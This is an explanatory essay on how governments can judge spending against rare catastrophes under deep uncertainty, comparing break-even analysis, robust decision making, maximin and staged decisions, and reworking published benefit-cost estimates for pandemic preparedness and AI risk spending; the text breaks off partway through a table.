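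The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), part of the US Department of Homeland Security, formally authorised airport body scanners in its 2016 rule, *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology*. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, had complained that the original proposal contained neither an estimate of the risk reduction nor a break-even analysis. TSA added a break-even analysis after the public comments.

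TSA estimated that the scanners cost $204.57 million a year. It also estimated the loss if a suicide bomber destroyed each of five types of airliner, valuing each death at $9.1 million and adding the cost of the plane and the emergency response. The loss would be $4.8 billion for an Airbus A380 with about 480 people on board and $1.1 billion for a Boeing 737-700 with about 110. The scanners therefore break even if they prevent one A380 attack every 23.5 years or one 737-700 attack every 5.25 years. They actually need to prevent fewer attacks than this, because TSA left out indirect losses, such as the economic damage if people became afraid to fly.

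It is hard to tell whether the scanners do this well. TSA lists four plots with non-metallic explosives between 2001 and 2012, none of which brought down a plane. One involved bombs in printer cartridges, which passenger scanners would not have found. The bombers of 2001 and 2009 boarded in Europe, where TSA does not run the checkpoints. Scanners might also deter attackers, or divert them to other targets. TSA classifies its information on how well the scanners work, so the public cannot check the most important judgement.

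LaTourrette and Willis (2007), in *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, allowed for diversion by looking at all terrorism at once. They studied a plan to require passports or similar documents from people entering the United States by land. Using an insurance model covering thousands of possible targets, they estimated the expected loss from terrorism at $2.7–5.2 billion a year, so the rule had to remove 7–13% of the risk to pay for itself. If the true loss was half as large, the required reduction doubled to 14–26%. The model's attack probabilities came from experts, so the break-even analysis still relied on expert judgement about the baseline. It also did not establish whether document checks would prevent a tenth of terrorism.

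At a 2011 workshop on such rules that RAND helped run, Hammitt made the general point that break-even analysis uses the same information as benefit-cost analysis and only presents it differently. A reader who accepts or rejects the result has to supply the missing estimate, usually without writing it down. Break-even analysis can still settle a decision if every serious estimate falls on the same side of the threshold.

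The threshold for a catastrophe is often tiny, but a low threshold is no evidence that a particular programme meets it, because the threshold depends only on the cost and the loss. In the hypothetical country, every $1 billion programme, including one that does nothing, has the same threshold of a 0.001-point reduction in probability. The method therefore cannot rank two programmes that cost the same.

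### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making, which looks for an option that does tolerably well whatever turns out to be true. The legal scholar Daniel Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, describes the procedure, which has roughly these steps:

1. Analysts list the options and give each uncertain input a range of plausible values.
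2. They run a computer model of every option under hundreds or thousands of combinations of inputs, without saying which combinations are likely.
3. They search the results for the conditions in which each option does badly.
4. They redesign the options to remove those weaknesses, and run the model again.
5. They show decision-makers the weaknesses that remain.

In a small example for the hypothetical country, two inputs are uncertain. The baseline probability is either 0.001% or 0.1%, so the expected loss is either $1 billion or $100 billion. Attackers also may or may not be able to find a supplier that does not screen DNA orders. Screening costs $2 billion and removes half the risk if they cannot, but only 5% if they can. Protective equipment costs $10 billion and removes 40% of the risk in either case. The table gives each option's cost plus the remaining expected loss, in billions of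 dollars. Regret is how much worse an option does than the best option in the same scenario.

| Option | Low baseline, screening works | Low baseline, attackers evade it | High baseline, screening works | High baseline, attackers evade it | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100 | 100 | 58 |
| Screening | 2.5 | 3.0 | 52 | 97 | 28 |
| Equipment | 10.6 | 10.6 | 70 | 70 | 28 |
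| Both | 12.3 | 12.6 | 42 | 69 | 11.6 |

Screening alone fails if the baseline is high and attackers evade it, and equipment alone does badly if the baseline is high and screening would have worked. The combination of the two (step 4) does badly only if the baseline is low, in which case the country wastes about $11 billion. The analysts could then look for a cheaper combination, perhaps screening with a small stock of equipment that the government can expand if warning signs appear.

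The Institute of Medicine's *Environmental Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* (2013) lists several real applications of the method, including investment in hydrogen technology and the risk that pollution ruins a pristine lake. It also gives three limitations. The method tends to favour cautious options, because a robust option has to do reasonably well even in the worst scenario. It also needs a lot of computing, and sometimes no option does well across most scenarios, however long analysts search.

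The choice of scenarios can also act as an unstated probability distribution. If attackers can evade screening, the combination beats no action whenever the baseline is above about 0.028%. An analyst who spreads the scenarios evenly between 0.001% and 0.1% will find that the combination wins in 73% of them. An analyst who runs as many scenarios between 0.001% and 0.01% as between 0.01% and 0.1% will find that it wins in only 28%. Neither has stated a probability, but a minister who hears "it wins in 73% of scenarios" will probably treat the figure as one. A participant in the RAND workshop called such criteria potentially "dangerous because it can be misunderstood as hiding assumptions". The method is most useful for finding the conditions under which an option fails, and counts of how often an option succeeds are its least trustworthy result.

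### Maximin

The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst case is least bad. In the table above, the worst totals are $100 billion for no action, $97 billion for screening, $70 billion for equipment and $69 billion for both, so the rule selects doing both. The choice would be the same even if everyone thought the high baseline was almost impossible.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who ran the White House office that reviews regulations from 2009 to 2012, thinks that maximin is generally a terrible idea for regulation because it is likely to make people worse off. But Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, gives four conditions under which it is attractive:

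- The worst case is very bad and not improbable.
- The worst case is very improbable, but so bad that eliminating it may still pass an ordinary benefit-cost test.
- The probabilities have a fat tail.
- Nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes at all.

Officials do not need maximin to justify eliminating the worst case if doing so passes an ordinary benefit-cost test. A fat tail raises the expected loss, and an ordinary analysis can include that increase once the analyst has set an upper limit on the damage. Maximin is therefore useful mainly where nobody can assign probabilities. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, and many of them doubt that it exists. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) argues that it is real, but does not claim to know how regulators should respond and closes by asking for help.

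One objection is that precautions can also lead to catastrophe. A ban on research with dangerous pathogens would prevent the worst laboratory accident, but in its worst case a natural pandemic arrives and nobody has a vaccine. A long halt to AI development could prevent a loss of control but delay treatments that would have saved millions of people. If officials look only at the worst case of each option, they may find a disaster every time, and the rule doesn't account for one disaster being much more likely than another.

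Applied to the outcomes themselves, maximin selects no action in the hypothetical country. None of the four options makes the catastrophe impossible, so the worst outcome under each is that it happens. The country then loses $100 trillion if it has taken no action, and a further $12 billion in spending if it has taken both measures. Maximin selected both measures earlier only because the table gives expected losses, which already contain probabilities. The rule supports precaution only if a measure can rule out the catastrophe or make it less severe.

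Farber calls maximin a blunt tool and prefers a softer version, α-maxmin, which also considers the best case:

**score = α × worst case + (1 − α) × best case**

Officials have to decide what the best and worst plausible cases are, and how pessimistic to be (*α*). Farber likes the rule because politicians and the public can understand these questions. In one of Farber's examples, one model of a decision predicts $1 billion of harm and another predicts $10 billion. If *α* is 0.7, the score is $7.3 billion, the same as if the official had given the worse model a 70% probability.

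The weakness of α-maxmin is that it ignores every outcome between the best and worst cases. With equal weights on those two cases, equipment alone scores $40.3 billion in the example and the combination scores $40.7 billion, so the rule ranks equipment alone slightly ahead. But the combination would save $28 billion compared with equipment alone if the baseline is high and screening works. The rule leaves out this advantage because that scenario is neither the best nor the worst case for the combination.

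### Waiting and finding out more

Officials can sometimes put off a decision until they know more. Suppose a government can build permanent vaccine plants for $10 billion. If a threat is serious, the plants are worth $6 billion over the next five years and $24 billion after that; otherwise they are worth nothing. A study costing $0.5 billion would show by the end of the five years whether the threat is serious. In the meantime, the government could get the same protection by renting existing plants for $2 billion. The table shows the expected net benefit in billions of dollars, without discounting.

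| Option | 10% chance that the threat is serious | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | −7.0 | 5.0 | 17.0 |
| Study, then build if the threat is serious | 0.9 | 6.5 | 12.1 |
| Study and rent, then build if the threat is serious | −0.5 | 7.5 | 15.5 |

At a 50% chance, building now passes a benefit-cost test, but it is the worst of the three options. Waiting loses $6 billion of protection if the threat is serious, but avoids wasting $10 billion if it is not. Renting is better still because it provides protection during the wait and can be reversed.

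This approach also makes the disagreement about probabilities less important. Studying without renting is the best option for any probability between about 4% and 33%, studying and renting is best from 33% to 75%, and building now is best above 75%. An expert who estimates 5% and one who estimates 30% can therefore both support studying without renting.

Waiting is a mistake if the danger comes early. If the plants were worth $24 billion in the first five years and only $6 billion afterwards, they would no longer be worth building by the time the study was finished. Waiting is also worth less if the study is inaccurate. If it misses a fifth of serious threats, waiting without renting is worth $5.1 billion at a 50% chance, barely more than building now. Catastrophes are themselves irreversible, so the usual advice to avoid irreversible commitments can also be a reason to act early.

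US Customs and Border Protection was unsure what would happen if importers had to send it cargo data before goods left for the United States, so it issued an interim rule that it could adjust later. A trial period like this can show what a rule costs and whether companies comply. It is much less informative about the rule's effect on rare attacks, because a few years without one would be likely with or without the rule.

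Better evidence can be very valuable. Farber cites an estimate that learning early where climate thresholds lie could be worth up to 3% of gross world product. But such estimates hold only if research can find the answer in time. The adversarial collaboration on AI risk found no question expected to narrow the disagreement much by 2030. Research on AI risk could still be worth its cost if it changed a decision, but a government should not expect it to settle the disagreement soon.

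### Farber's proposals for regulatory analysis

Farber thinks that OMB's 2003 Circular A-4 treats deep uncertainty as an afterthought, because it does not tell agencies how to construct scenarios or what to do with the results. Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* gives the text that Farber would add. An agency that cannot quantify the likelihood of an outcome with confidence would have to:

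- state that it cannot
- explain why the outcome matters for the proposed rule
- summarise the credible scientific evidence
- evaluate the possible effects with generally accepted methods

Farber adapted this wording from the rules on environmental impact statements, which agencies and courts already know. An agency could not leave out a catastrophe just because it was unlikely, as long as the analysis had credible scientific support and was not "pure conjecture". The agency would also have to describe alternative scenarios, explain how it chose them, and consider formal methods such as α-maxmin, robust decision making and safe minimum standards, which rule out any option known to be dangerous.

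These requirements would make it harder for an agency to ignore a catastrophe, but they would do less to determine its decision. Farber lets the agency choose the method and acknowledges that decision theorists have not agreed on one. In the example of screening and equipment, an agency would choose both measures if it compared regrets, equipment alone if it used α-maxmin with equal weights, and no action if it applied maximin to outcomes. It could run all three and publish the result it preferred. Requiring it to explain its choice of method would give some protection, but a capable lawyer could write a credible explanation for any of the three.

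Excluding conjecture also reintroduces judgments about likelihood. An engineered pandemic would presumably qualify for analysis and an alien invasion would not, and the obvious difference is that the pandemic is much more probable. Officials who select a "plausible" worst case for α-maxmin have to make the same kind of judgment.

### Whether probabilities can be avoided

Some analysts conclude that it is better to state a probability openly, even a rough one. Two officials from the Department of Homeland Security told the RAND workshop that missing data are a reason to use probabilities. They quoted the risk analysts Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, who wrote in 1981 that without enough data "there is nothing else one can do but use probability". On this view, every choice implies a probability, including a finance ministry's decision to reject a programme whose effect nobody can estimate.

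A well-known experiment suggests that choices do not always imply a probability. One urn contains half red balls and half blue, and another contains red and blue balls in unknown proportions. Most people prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever colour they are betting on. Preferring it for a bet on red implies that they think fewer than half the balls in the second urn are red, but then they should prefer the second urn for a bet on blue. No single probability fits both choices, but an α-maxmin rule does. With a weight *α* of 0.6 on the worst case, and the share of red balls anywhere from none to all, a $1 bet on either colour from the unknown urn scores 40 cents, compared with 50 cents for the known urn.

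Farber accepts that this behaviour may be irrational in a laboratory but finds it more reasonable outside. If two models of a real danger disagree completely, people probably do not understand the danger, and the truth may be something that neither model contains, just as the urn might also contain green balls. This is a good reason to distrust an average of the two models, but a weaker reason to give up on probability. Analysts can include the chance that every model is wrong, as Ord and colleagues do, although their estimate of that chance is also a guess.

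A decision does imply a limit on the baseline probability. If attackers can evade screening, a government that wants benefits to exceed costs should buy both measures rather than do nothing only if it thinks the baseline probability is above about 0.028%. It does not have to decide whether the true figure is 0.05% or 1%. Officials who could never agree on a number may well agree on whether it is above the limit, and if they cannot, their disagreement matters for the decision.

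Some options can be compared without a baseline probability. Suppose one agency spends $1 billion to remove 1% of the risk of an engineered pandemic, while another rejects a measure that would remove 5% of the same risk for the same price. Moving the money to the rejected measure would remove five times as much risk, whether the baseline is 0.001% or 10%. The government would still need to estimate the relative risk reductions.

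Farber's text could also call for the agency to report the range of probabilities over which its preferred option beats the alternatives. The agency could calculate that range without endorsing any probability within it, and critics would know that they had to argue for a probability outside it.

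## How the inputs decide results for biological risk

Shulman and Thornley argue that a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters passes an ordinary US benefit-cost test. Nearly all the money in the package would go to biological measures, although most of the risk comes from AI. Their calculation has six steps:

1. The baseline probability of an event that kills at least 5 billion people is 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade.
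2. The package lowers that probability by at least 0.1 percentage points over the next decade.
3. The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so each American has at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in such an event. The package therefore saves about 181,500 of 330 million Americans in expectation.
4. At $7 million each, the lowest value that the Department of Transportation then used, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
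5. Discounting over ten years at 7% reduces this to $646 billion.
6. The package costs less than $400 billion, so the benefits are at least 1.6 times the costs.

Most of these choices are cautious. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays the whole cost at the start and gets the whole benefit at the end of the decade. They ignore foreign lives and any disaster that kills fewer than 5 billion people. About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so the package would still pass the benefit-cost test, with a benefit of $517 billion, if the government ignored everyone born later.

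Their own best guess for the risk reduction is 0.5 points. They describe the resulting benefit-cost ratio as over 5, but it is about 8. A higher VSL and a lower discount rate raise it above 20.

| Risk reduction | VSL and discount rate | Benefit | Benefit divided by cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | $7 million, 7% | $646 billion | 1.6 |
| 0.1 points | $11.8 million, 3% | $1.6 trillion | 4.0 |
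| 0.5 points | $7 million, 7% | $3.2 trillion | 8.1 |
| 0.5 points | $11.8 million, 3% | $8.0 trillion | 20 |

Changing both official values multiplies the result by 2.5, and changing the risk reduction multiplies it by five. The risk reduction is also the input with the least evidence.

### One world in a thousand

Shulman and Thornley argue for the 0.1 points with a thought experiment, not with data or a panel of forecasters. They imagine a huge set of worlds that resemble ours in 2025 but differ in everything we are uncertain about, in proportion to the evidence. They claim that in at least one world in 1,000, the package would prevent a global catastrophe within the decade. They call this "a low bar" and find it plausible that the package meets it.

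The thought experiment makes a reduction of 0.1 percentage points easier to picture, but it isn't evidence that the package would achieve that reduction. It is more useful for comparing the claimed reduction with the baseline risk. Without the package, 18 or 19 of the 1,000 worlds would suffer a catastrophe. The package would have to prevent one of these catastrophes to match the minimum claim, and five to match the preferred estimate. If the baseline probability were ten times lower, there would be fewer than two catastrophes to prevent. Preventing one would then mean removing more than half the risk, and preventing five would be impossible.

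The package breaks even if it reduces risk by about 0.06 percentage points. That is 3% of Shulman and Thornley's baseline risk, but it would be a third of a baseline ten times lower. Many people would accept that $400 billion could remove 3% of the risk but doubt that it could remove a third.

A different way of valuing life also brings the result close to break-even. Health economists often value quality-adjusted life-years (years of life in full health). At $100,000 per year, Shulman and Thornley put the benefit of a 0.1-point reduction at $412 billion, which barely covers the cost. At $50,000, a threshold that US analysts often cite, the benefit would be $206 billion, less than the package costs. Shulman and Thornley fairly object that nobody has updated the $50,000 threshold for inflation or rising incomes since the 1990s.

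### Where the money goes

Shulman and Thornley list costs of $319.6 billion and round the total up generously. The largest item is the Biden administration's 2023 budget request for biological defence, $88.2 billion over five years, which they double to cover ten years. The second largest is a Nucleic Acid Observatory, a network that would look for new pathogens by monitoring genetic material in waterways and wastewater. It would cost $18.4 billion to set up and $10.4 billion a year to run.

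The table shows how much each item would have to reduce risk to pay for itself, using the $7 million VSL and the 7% discount rate. The last column gives that reduction as a share of the risk from the relevant hazard. Ord's estimates imply a ten-year risk of 0.30% from engineered pandemics, 0.51% from nuclear war and 1.05% from AI.

| Item | Cost over ten years | Break-even risk reduction | Share of the hazard's risk |
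|---|---|---|---|
| Biological defence request | $176.4 billion | 0.027 points | 9% |
| Nucleic Acid Observatory | $122.4 billion | 0.019 points | 6% |
| Support for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion | 0.0001 points | 0.04% |
| Nuclear measures | $10 billion | 0.0015 points | 0.3% |
| AI safety and governance | $10 billion | 0.0015 points | 0.15% |

The biological items cost about $300 billion and have to remove about 15% of the biological risk. The AI items have to remove only about 0.15% of the AI risk because they cost much less and AI accounts for more than half of the total risk.

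A package can therefore pass even if most of its money is badly spent. Suppose the biological items remove 5% of the biological risk and the AI items remove 10% of the AI risk. The total reduction is 0.12 percentage points, so Shulman and Thornley's minimum claim is true and the package passes. But the biological items return $98 billion for their $300 billion, while the AI items return $677 billion for $10 billion. A government that knew this would fund the AI items and cut the biological ones.

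The preferred estimate of 0.5 points is also a problem because it exceeds the entire biological risk of 0.30 points. Even if the $300 billion removed half of the biological risk, the $20 billion for AI and nuclear war would have to remove more than a fifth of the risk from those two hazards. That may be possible, but then the $20 billion would produce most of the benefit.

Ord's estimate of 3% per century for engineered pandemics covers only existential catastrophes. If the chance of an engineered pandemic that kills 5 billion people were 6% per century, the biological items would have to remove about 7.5% of the risk. The superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave only a 0.8% chance that an engineered pathogen kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. Even if every such event killed 5 billion people, the biological items would have to remove about 45% of that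 risk. Under the same assumption, they would have to remove 12% if the chance were 3%, as the tournament's experts estimated.

Shulman and Thornley's argument does not establish whether 15% is realistic. The panel that expected safeguards to remove 68% of the risk in one AI scenario was judging different measures, mainly controls on AI models and DNA orders. The United States spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019, so $30 billion a year would be a tenfold increase, and the last dollars would probably achieve much less than the first. Support for the Biological Weapons Convention, the cheapest biological item, looks the safest because it needs to remove only one part in 2,500 of the biological risk.

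### A calculation from COVID-19 alone

In a footnote, Shulman and Thornley give another argument for the biological items, which needs no forecast of an unprecedented event. It counts only pandemics about as damaging as COVID-19. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers put the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. The world has had about one pandemic that bad in a century, which suggests a yearly probability of 1%. Lowering that to 0.8% would be worth

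**0.2% × $16 trillion = $32 billion a year**

The biological items cost about $30 billion a year, so they only narrowly pass the benefit-cost test. They break even if they lower the yearly probability of catastrophe by 0.19 percentage points, or 19% of the baseline.

Better figures would probably widen the margin. Cutler and Summers made their $16 trillion estimate in October 2020 and assumed 625,000 American deaths, but the confirmed total has since passed 1.2 million. Valuing the extra deaths at $7 million each raises the cost to about $20 trillion and lowers the required reduction to 15%. If pandemics like COVID-19 have a yearly probability of 2–3%, as the simulation by Madhav and colleagues suggests, the required reduction is 6–9% even at the original $16 trillion. But a single event in a century is compatible with a yearly probability anywhere from about 0.03% to 5.5%.

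A government could accept this argument even if it believed that engineered pandemics will never happen. The argument can justify measures that work against ordinary pandemics, such as prototype vaccines, better protective equipment and early detection. It can also justify treatments and faster vaccination, because making pandemics a fifth less damaging is worth as much as making them a fifth less frequent.

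Using COVID-19 as the baseline cannot justify the nuclear and AI items, and it gives little support to measures against deliberate attacks, such as tracing a pathogen to its maker or investigating breaches of the Biological Weapons Convention. It solves the problem of the baseline probability, but the effect of the spending is still assumed. Shulman and Thornley write that a 20% reduction "seems easily achievable", with no more evidence than they have for the 0.1 points.

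The two benefits can be added together because a repeat of COVID-19 and a pandemic that kills 5 billion people are different events. If the biological items reduced both risks by the same percentage, they would break even at a reduction of about 8%, roughly half of what either argument requires alone. This combined argument is the strongest one for the items, and it depends almost as much on the small pandemics as on the enormous ones.

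### Preventing extinction, counting only present lives

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, studied a cheaper programme. The World Bank had estimated that bringing every country's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards would cost $1.9–3.4 billion a year and prevent at least 20% of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie priced a century of this protection at $250 billion. They assumed that it would lower the risk of human extinction by only 1% of the baseline, since anyone trying to cause extinction would design a pathogen to defeat medical countermeasures. They then calculated

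**cost per life-year = *C* / (*N* × *L* × *R*)**

where *C* is the cost, *N* is the expected number of events in a century, *L* is the number of life-years lost in each, and *R* is the relative risk reduction.

Their headline results count all the people who might live over the next 1.6 million years, which makes almost any reduction in extinction risk look cheap. For policymakers with shorter horizons, they discounted future lives at 1–5% a year, which still gives some weight to later generations. The table instead counts only the 7 billion people in their estimate of the current population, at 50 life-years each.

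| Source of the baseline | Chance of extinction per century | Cost per life-year |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 conference survey, engineered pandemic | 2% | $3,600 |
| 2008 conference survey, natural pandemic | 0.05% | $143,000 |
| Power law fitted to terrorist attacks | 0.014% | $510,000 |
| Power law fitted to wars | 0.005% | $1.4 million |
| Research on potential pandemic pathogens | 0.00016–0.008% | $890,000–$45 million |

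If a life-year is valued at $100,000, the programme passes the benefit-cost test only with the survey's figure for engineered pandemics. It breaks even at an extinction risk of about 0.07% per century. The baseline risk estimates differ by a factor of more than 10,000, so the choice between them matters more than any plausible correction to the programme's cost or its assumed 1% effect.

None of the baselines is well established. The survey was informal, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie warn that its answers were probably unreliable. For the last row, they started from Gryphon Scientific's estimate that US research has a 0.002–0.1% yearly chance of causing a pandemic by accident. They doubled it to include deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four to include other countries. Then they assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would cause extinction, which they call "somewhat arbitrary". Changing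 that to one in 100 would multiply the risk by 100 and bring the upper end of the range within the $100,000 limit.

The power laws extrapolate from small attacks to the death of most of humanity. If the chance that an attack kills more than *x* people falls as *x*<sup>−0.5</sup>, about one attack in 70,000 kills more than 5 billion. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume one attack a year and a one in ten chance that an attack on that scale leads to extinction. An official analysis would also count the nine in ten that do not. Broadening the definition of catastrophe to include them, with the same 1% effect and 5 billion deaths each, lowers the cost to about $71,000 per life-year, and the programme passes on the same evidence.

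Millett and Snyder-Beattie say the programme is good value for short-term policymakers if the extinction risk exceeds 0.0001 a year. That threshold is much higher than it needs to be. In their discounted figures, the programme costs $100,000 per life-year at a risk about 40 times lower, and in the figures for present lives it costs the same at a risk 14 times lower.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie compare extinction with biological crimes, terrorism and warfare, but leave out the programme's most obvious benefit, preventing ordinary natural pandemics through better health systems. If influenza and coronaviruses kill an average of 2.5 million people a year, as Madhav and colleagues estimate, preventing 20% of those deaths costs about $100 per life-year. This assumes that each death prevented saves 50 years of life, which is too high for many victims, and the 20% may also be optimistic. But even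 if both figures were five times too high, the programme would cost $2,500 per life-year and would easily pass a benefit-cost test without counting extinction.

### Building vaccine factories in advance

The strongest of these analyses evaluates a programme whose effect economists can model from observations. In *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023) estimated what the world would gain by building vaccine factories before the next pandemic. The programme would cost $60 billion at the start and $5 billion a year afterwards. It would shorten a pandemic but would not make one less likely.

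For the baseline, Glennerster and colleagues use the corrected curve by Marani and colleagues and the rate at which epidemics have begun in the past 20 years. The yearly probability of a pandemic at least as severe as COVID-19 is then about 1%. They value each death at $1.3 million, a worldwide VSL. They estimate lost output from five past pandemics and add the future earnings that pupils lose when schools close. The expected loss from all pandemics is $712 billion a year, 73% of it from deaths.

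They then simulate a vaccination campaign with and without the programme. Without it, governments still rush to build factories once a pandemic starts, but can make at most 4.5 billion courses of vaccine a year. With it, they have enough capacity to vaccinate 70% of the world in six months, about seven months sooner than without the programme. In the model, there is a 20% chance that no vaccine works, only 30% of the factories can start making a successful vaccine as soon as regulators approve it, and vaccines can prevent at most half of the harm.

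The programme adds $539 billion in benefits and $35 billion in costs, a net gain of $504 billion. This estimate covers only the next serious pandemic. The table shows how the net gain changes when one input changes and the others stay the same.

| Input | Main value | Net gain with a less favourable value | Net gain with a more favourable value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a pandemic like COVID-19 | about 1% | $293 billion (half) | $749 billion (double) |
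| Most severe pandemic possible, in deaths per 1,000 people a year | 17.8 | $402 billion (half) | $1,255 billion (no limit short of extinction) |
| Share of the harm that vaccines can prevent | 50% | $288 billion (30%) | $719 billion (70%) |
| VSL | $1.3 million | $399 billion ($1 million) | $609 billion ($1.6 million) |
| Discount rate | 4% | $328 billion (6%) | $1,045 billion (2%) |

The limit on severity has the largest effect, as expected given the fat tail of pandemic deaths. Glennerster and colleagues set it at the highest credible estimate for the 1918 influenza, and removing it more than doubles the gain. No single change in the table makes the programme's costs exceed its benefits. For that to happen, the chance of a pandemic would have to be 20 times lower, or the share of the harm that vaccines can prevent would have to fall from 50% to 3%. In a rough calculation, combining all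 five less favourable values still leaves a gain of about $50 billion.

The model also gives marginal returns, which are not available for Shulman and Thornley's package. Half the programme costs $30 billion up front and yields a net gain of $303 billion. Spending the other $30 billion adds $201 billion to that gain, and a further $53 billion, for a total of $113 billion, adds another $201 billion. Each additional dollar buys less, but even the largest version is worth building if costs rise no faster than the model assumes.

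Public money would probably displace little private investment. COVID-19 vaccines sold for $6–40 per course, while the capacity to produce one course per year was worth about $5,800 to society in early 2021, so companies had little reason to build as much capacity as the world needed. Glennerster, Che and colleagues likewise find in *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics* that manufacturers often lack incentives for speed and extra capacity. A country could also gain by acting alone. The United States would gain a net $61 billion, or $183 per person, from its own programme, which matters because official analyses usually focus on a country's own residents.

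The main practical risk is that the factories will not work when governments need them. During COVID-19, the American company Emergent BioSolutions failed to deliver on its reserve contracts because of contamination. The analysis is also of limited use for engineered pandemics, because its limit on severity excludes anything worse than the 1918 flu pandemic and an attacker might choose a pathogen for which no vaccine works.

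| Analysis | Baseline | Assumed effect | Result | Input that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Thornley, whole package | 1.85% per decade | 0.1–0.5 points | benefits 1.6–20 times costs | risk reduction |
| Shulman and Thornley, COVID-19 only | 1% a year | 0.2 points | $32 billion a year, for about $30 billion | risk reduction |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, present lives | 0.00016–2% per century | 1% of the baseline | $3,600–$45 million per life-year | baseline probability |
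| Glennerster, Snyder and Tan | about 1% a year | vaccination seven months sooner | net gain of $504 billion | severity of the worst pandemics |

The case for spending is most secure for the most common kinds of event. A government needs to settle the probability of an engineered pandemic before it spends a large sum on measures that would help only against one, but not before it pays for vaccine factories or basic health systems.

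### Why the programmes cannot be judged one at a time

Martin and Pindyck (2015) explain in *Averting Catastrophes* why a government should not always fund every programme that passes a benefit-cost test on its own. In their simplest example, a society faces two catastrophes, each certain to halve its future consumption. It can prevent either one by giving up 35% of its consumption now and in the future. While it faces both, it would give up as much as 40% to prevent one, so each project passes a benefit-cost test. But the society does best by preventing only one, because the first sacrifice leaves it poorer and a second would harm it more than the remaining catastrophe would.

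The general rule is that benefits add but costs multiply. Let *w* be the largest share of consumption that people would give up to prevent a catastrophe, *τ* the share that prevention costs, and *η* their aversion to risk, which is above 1. Martin and Pindyck convert both shares into changes in wellbeing:

***B* = (1 − *w*)<sup>1−*η*</sup> − 1 and *K* = (1 − *τ*)<sup>1−*η*</sup> − 1**

The best set of projects is the one with the highest value of

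**(1 + sum of the *B*s) / (product of the (1 + *K*)s)**

If the government is already preventing other catastrophes, a new project is worth adding only if its *B*/*K* exceeds 1 plus the sum of the *B*s for those other catastrophes. An ordinary benefit-cost test would require only that *B*/*K* exceed 1.

Martin and Pindyck apply the rule to seven threats, using figures they describe as rough. A "mega-virus" has a 2% yearly chance, and preventing it would cost 2% of consumption. Bioterrorism has a 4% yearly chance but does much less damage, and preventing it would cost 3% of consumption. With *η* at 2, the government should prevent both. With *η* at 4, it should prevent the mega-virus but not bioterrorism, even though people would pay 7.9% of consumption to eliminate bioterrorism. Bioterrorism fails the rule because its *B*/*K* is 2.9, and preventing the virus, climate catastrophe, nuclear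 terrorism and floods raises the required *B*/*K* to 4.8.

The government has to compare whole sets of projects, because picking the best project and then adding others in order does not always find the best set. In another of Martin and Pindyck's examples, one project is better than either of two smaller ones alone, but the two smaller ones together are better than any set that includes the larger project.

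This effect is modest for programmes of the size governments are considering. Shulman and Thornley's package would cost less than 0.2% of US output a year and would remove only part of each risk. In Martin and Pindyck's model, removing 15% of the mega-virus risk raises the benefit-cost ratio required of other projects from 1 to 1.03 if *η* is 2, and to 1.3 if *η* is 4. A project that returns ten times its cost would still pass, but one that barely passes when assessed alone might not.

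Overlap between programmes is a more immediate problem. Shulman and Thornley give an example in which an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people and, if it does, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research would halve the first probability, and the Nucleic Acid Observatory would halve the second. Either measure alone would reduce the total risk by 0.5 percentage points. Two agencies that evaluated the measures separately and added the results would conclude that together they eliminate the risk, but a quarter of it would remain.

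## How the inputs decide results for AI risk

The biological programmes had itemised costs. The best-known economic analysis of AI risk instead asks how much of its income a country should devote to safety, without specifying what the money buys. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, models a typical American who divides income *y* between consumption *c* and spending on safety *x*. The danger is a one-off risk of extinction at the end of a period of *T* years. The person maximises

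***u*(*c*) + (1 − *δ*(*x*)) × *β* × *V*, where *c* + *x* = *y***

Here *u*(*c*) is wellbeing from consumption during the period, *V* is the value of life after it, and *β* is a discount factor. The probability of extinction is

***δ*(*x*) = (1 − *φ*)*δ*<sub>0</sub> + *φδ*<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−*αNx*</sup>**

- *δ*<sub>0</sub> is the baseline probability, which Jones sets at 1% over ten years.
- *φ* is the share of that risk that money could ever remove, set at 50%.
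- *N* is the number of people who each spend *x*, so *Nx* is total spending.
- *α* is how quickly spending removes the removable part. Jones derives it from a more intuitive number, *ξ*, the share of the removable risk that a full year's GDP would eliminate. This is also set at 50%, which makes *αN* = −*T* ln(1 − *ξ*) = 6.9.

This is the same curve of diminishing returns as in the earlier example of average and marginal effects. Spending a year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and no amount of money lowers it below 0.5%.

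Jones values a life at $10 million, or about 180 times yearly consumption per person. A 40-year-old with 40 years to live will have only 30 left when the danger arrives, and Jones also discounts by about 1% a year, so the value falls to roughly 122 years of consumption. With income set to 1, the best level of spending solves

**e<sup>*αNx*</sup> = *αN* × *φδ*<sub>0</sub> × 122 × (1 − *x*)<sup>2</sup>**

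The last factor accounts for consumption becoming more valuable as people give up more of it. The solution is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones then changes one input at a time.

| Input | Main value | Best spending with a lower value | Best spending with a higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
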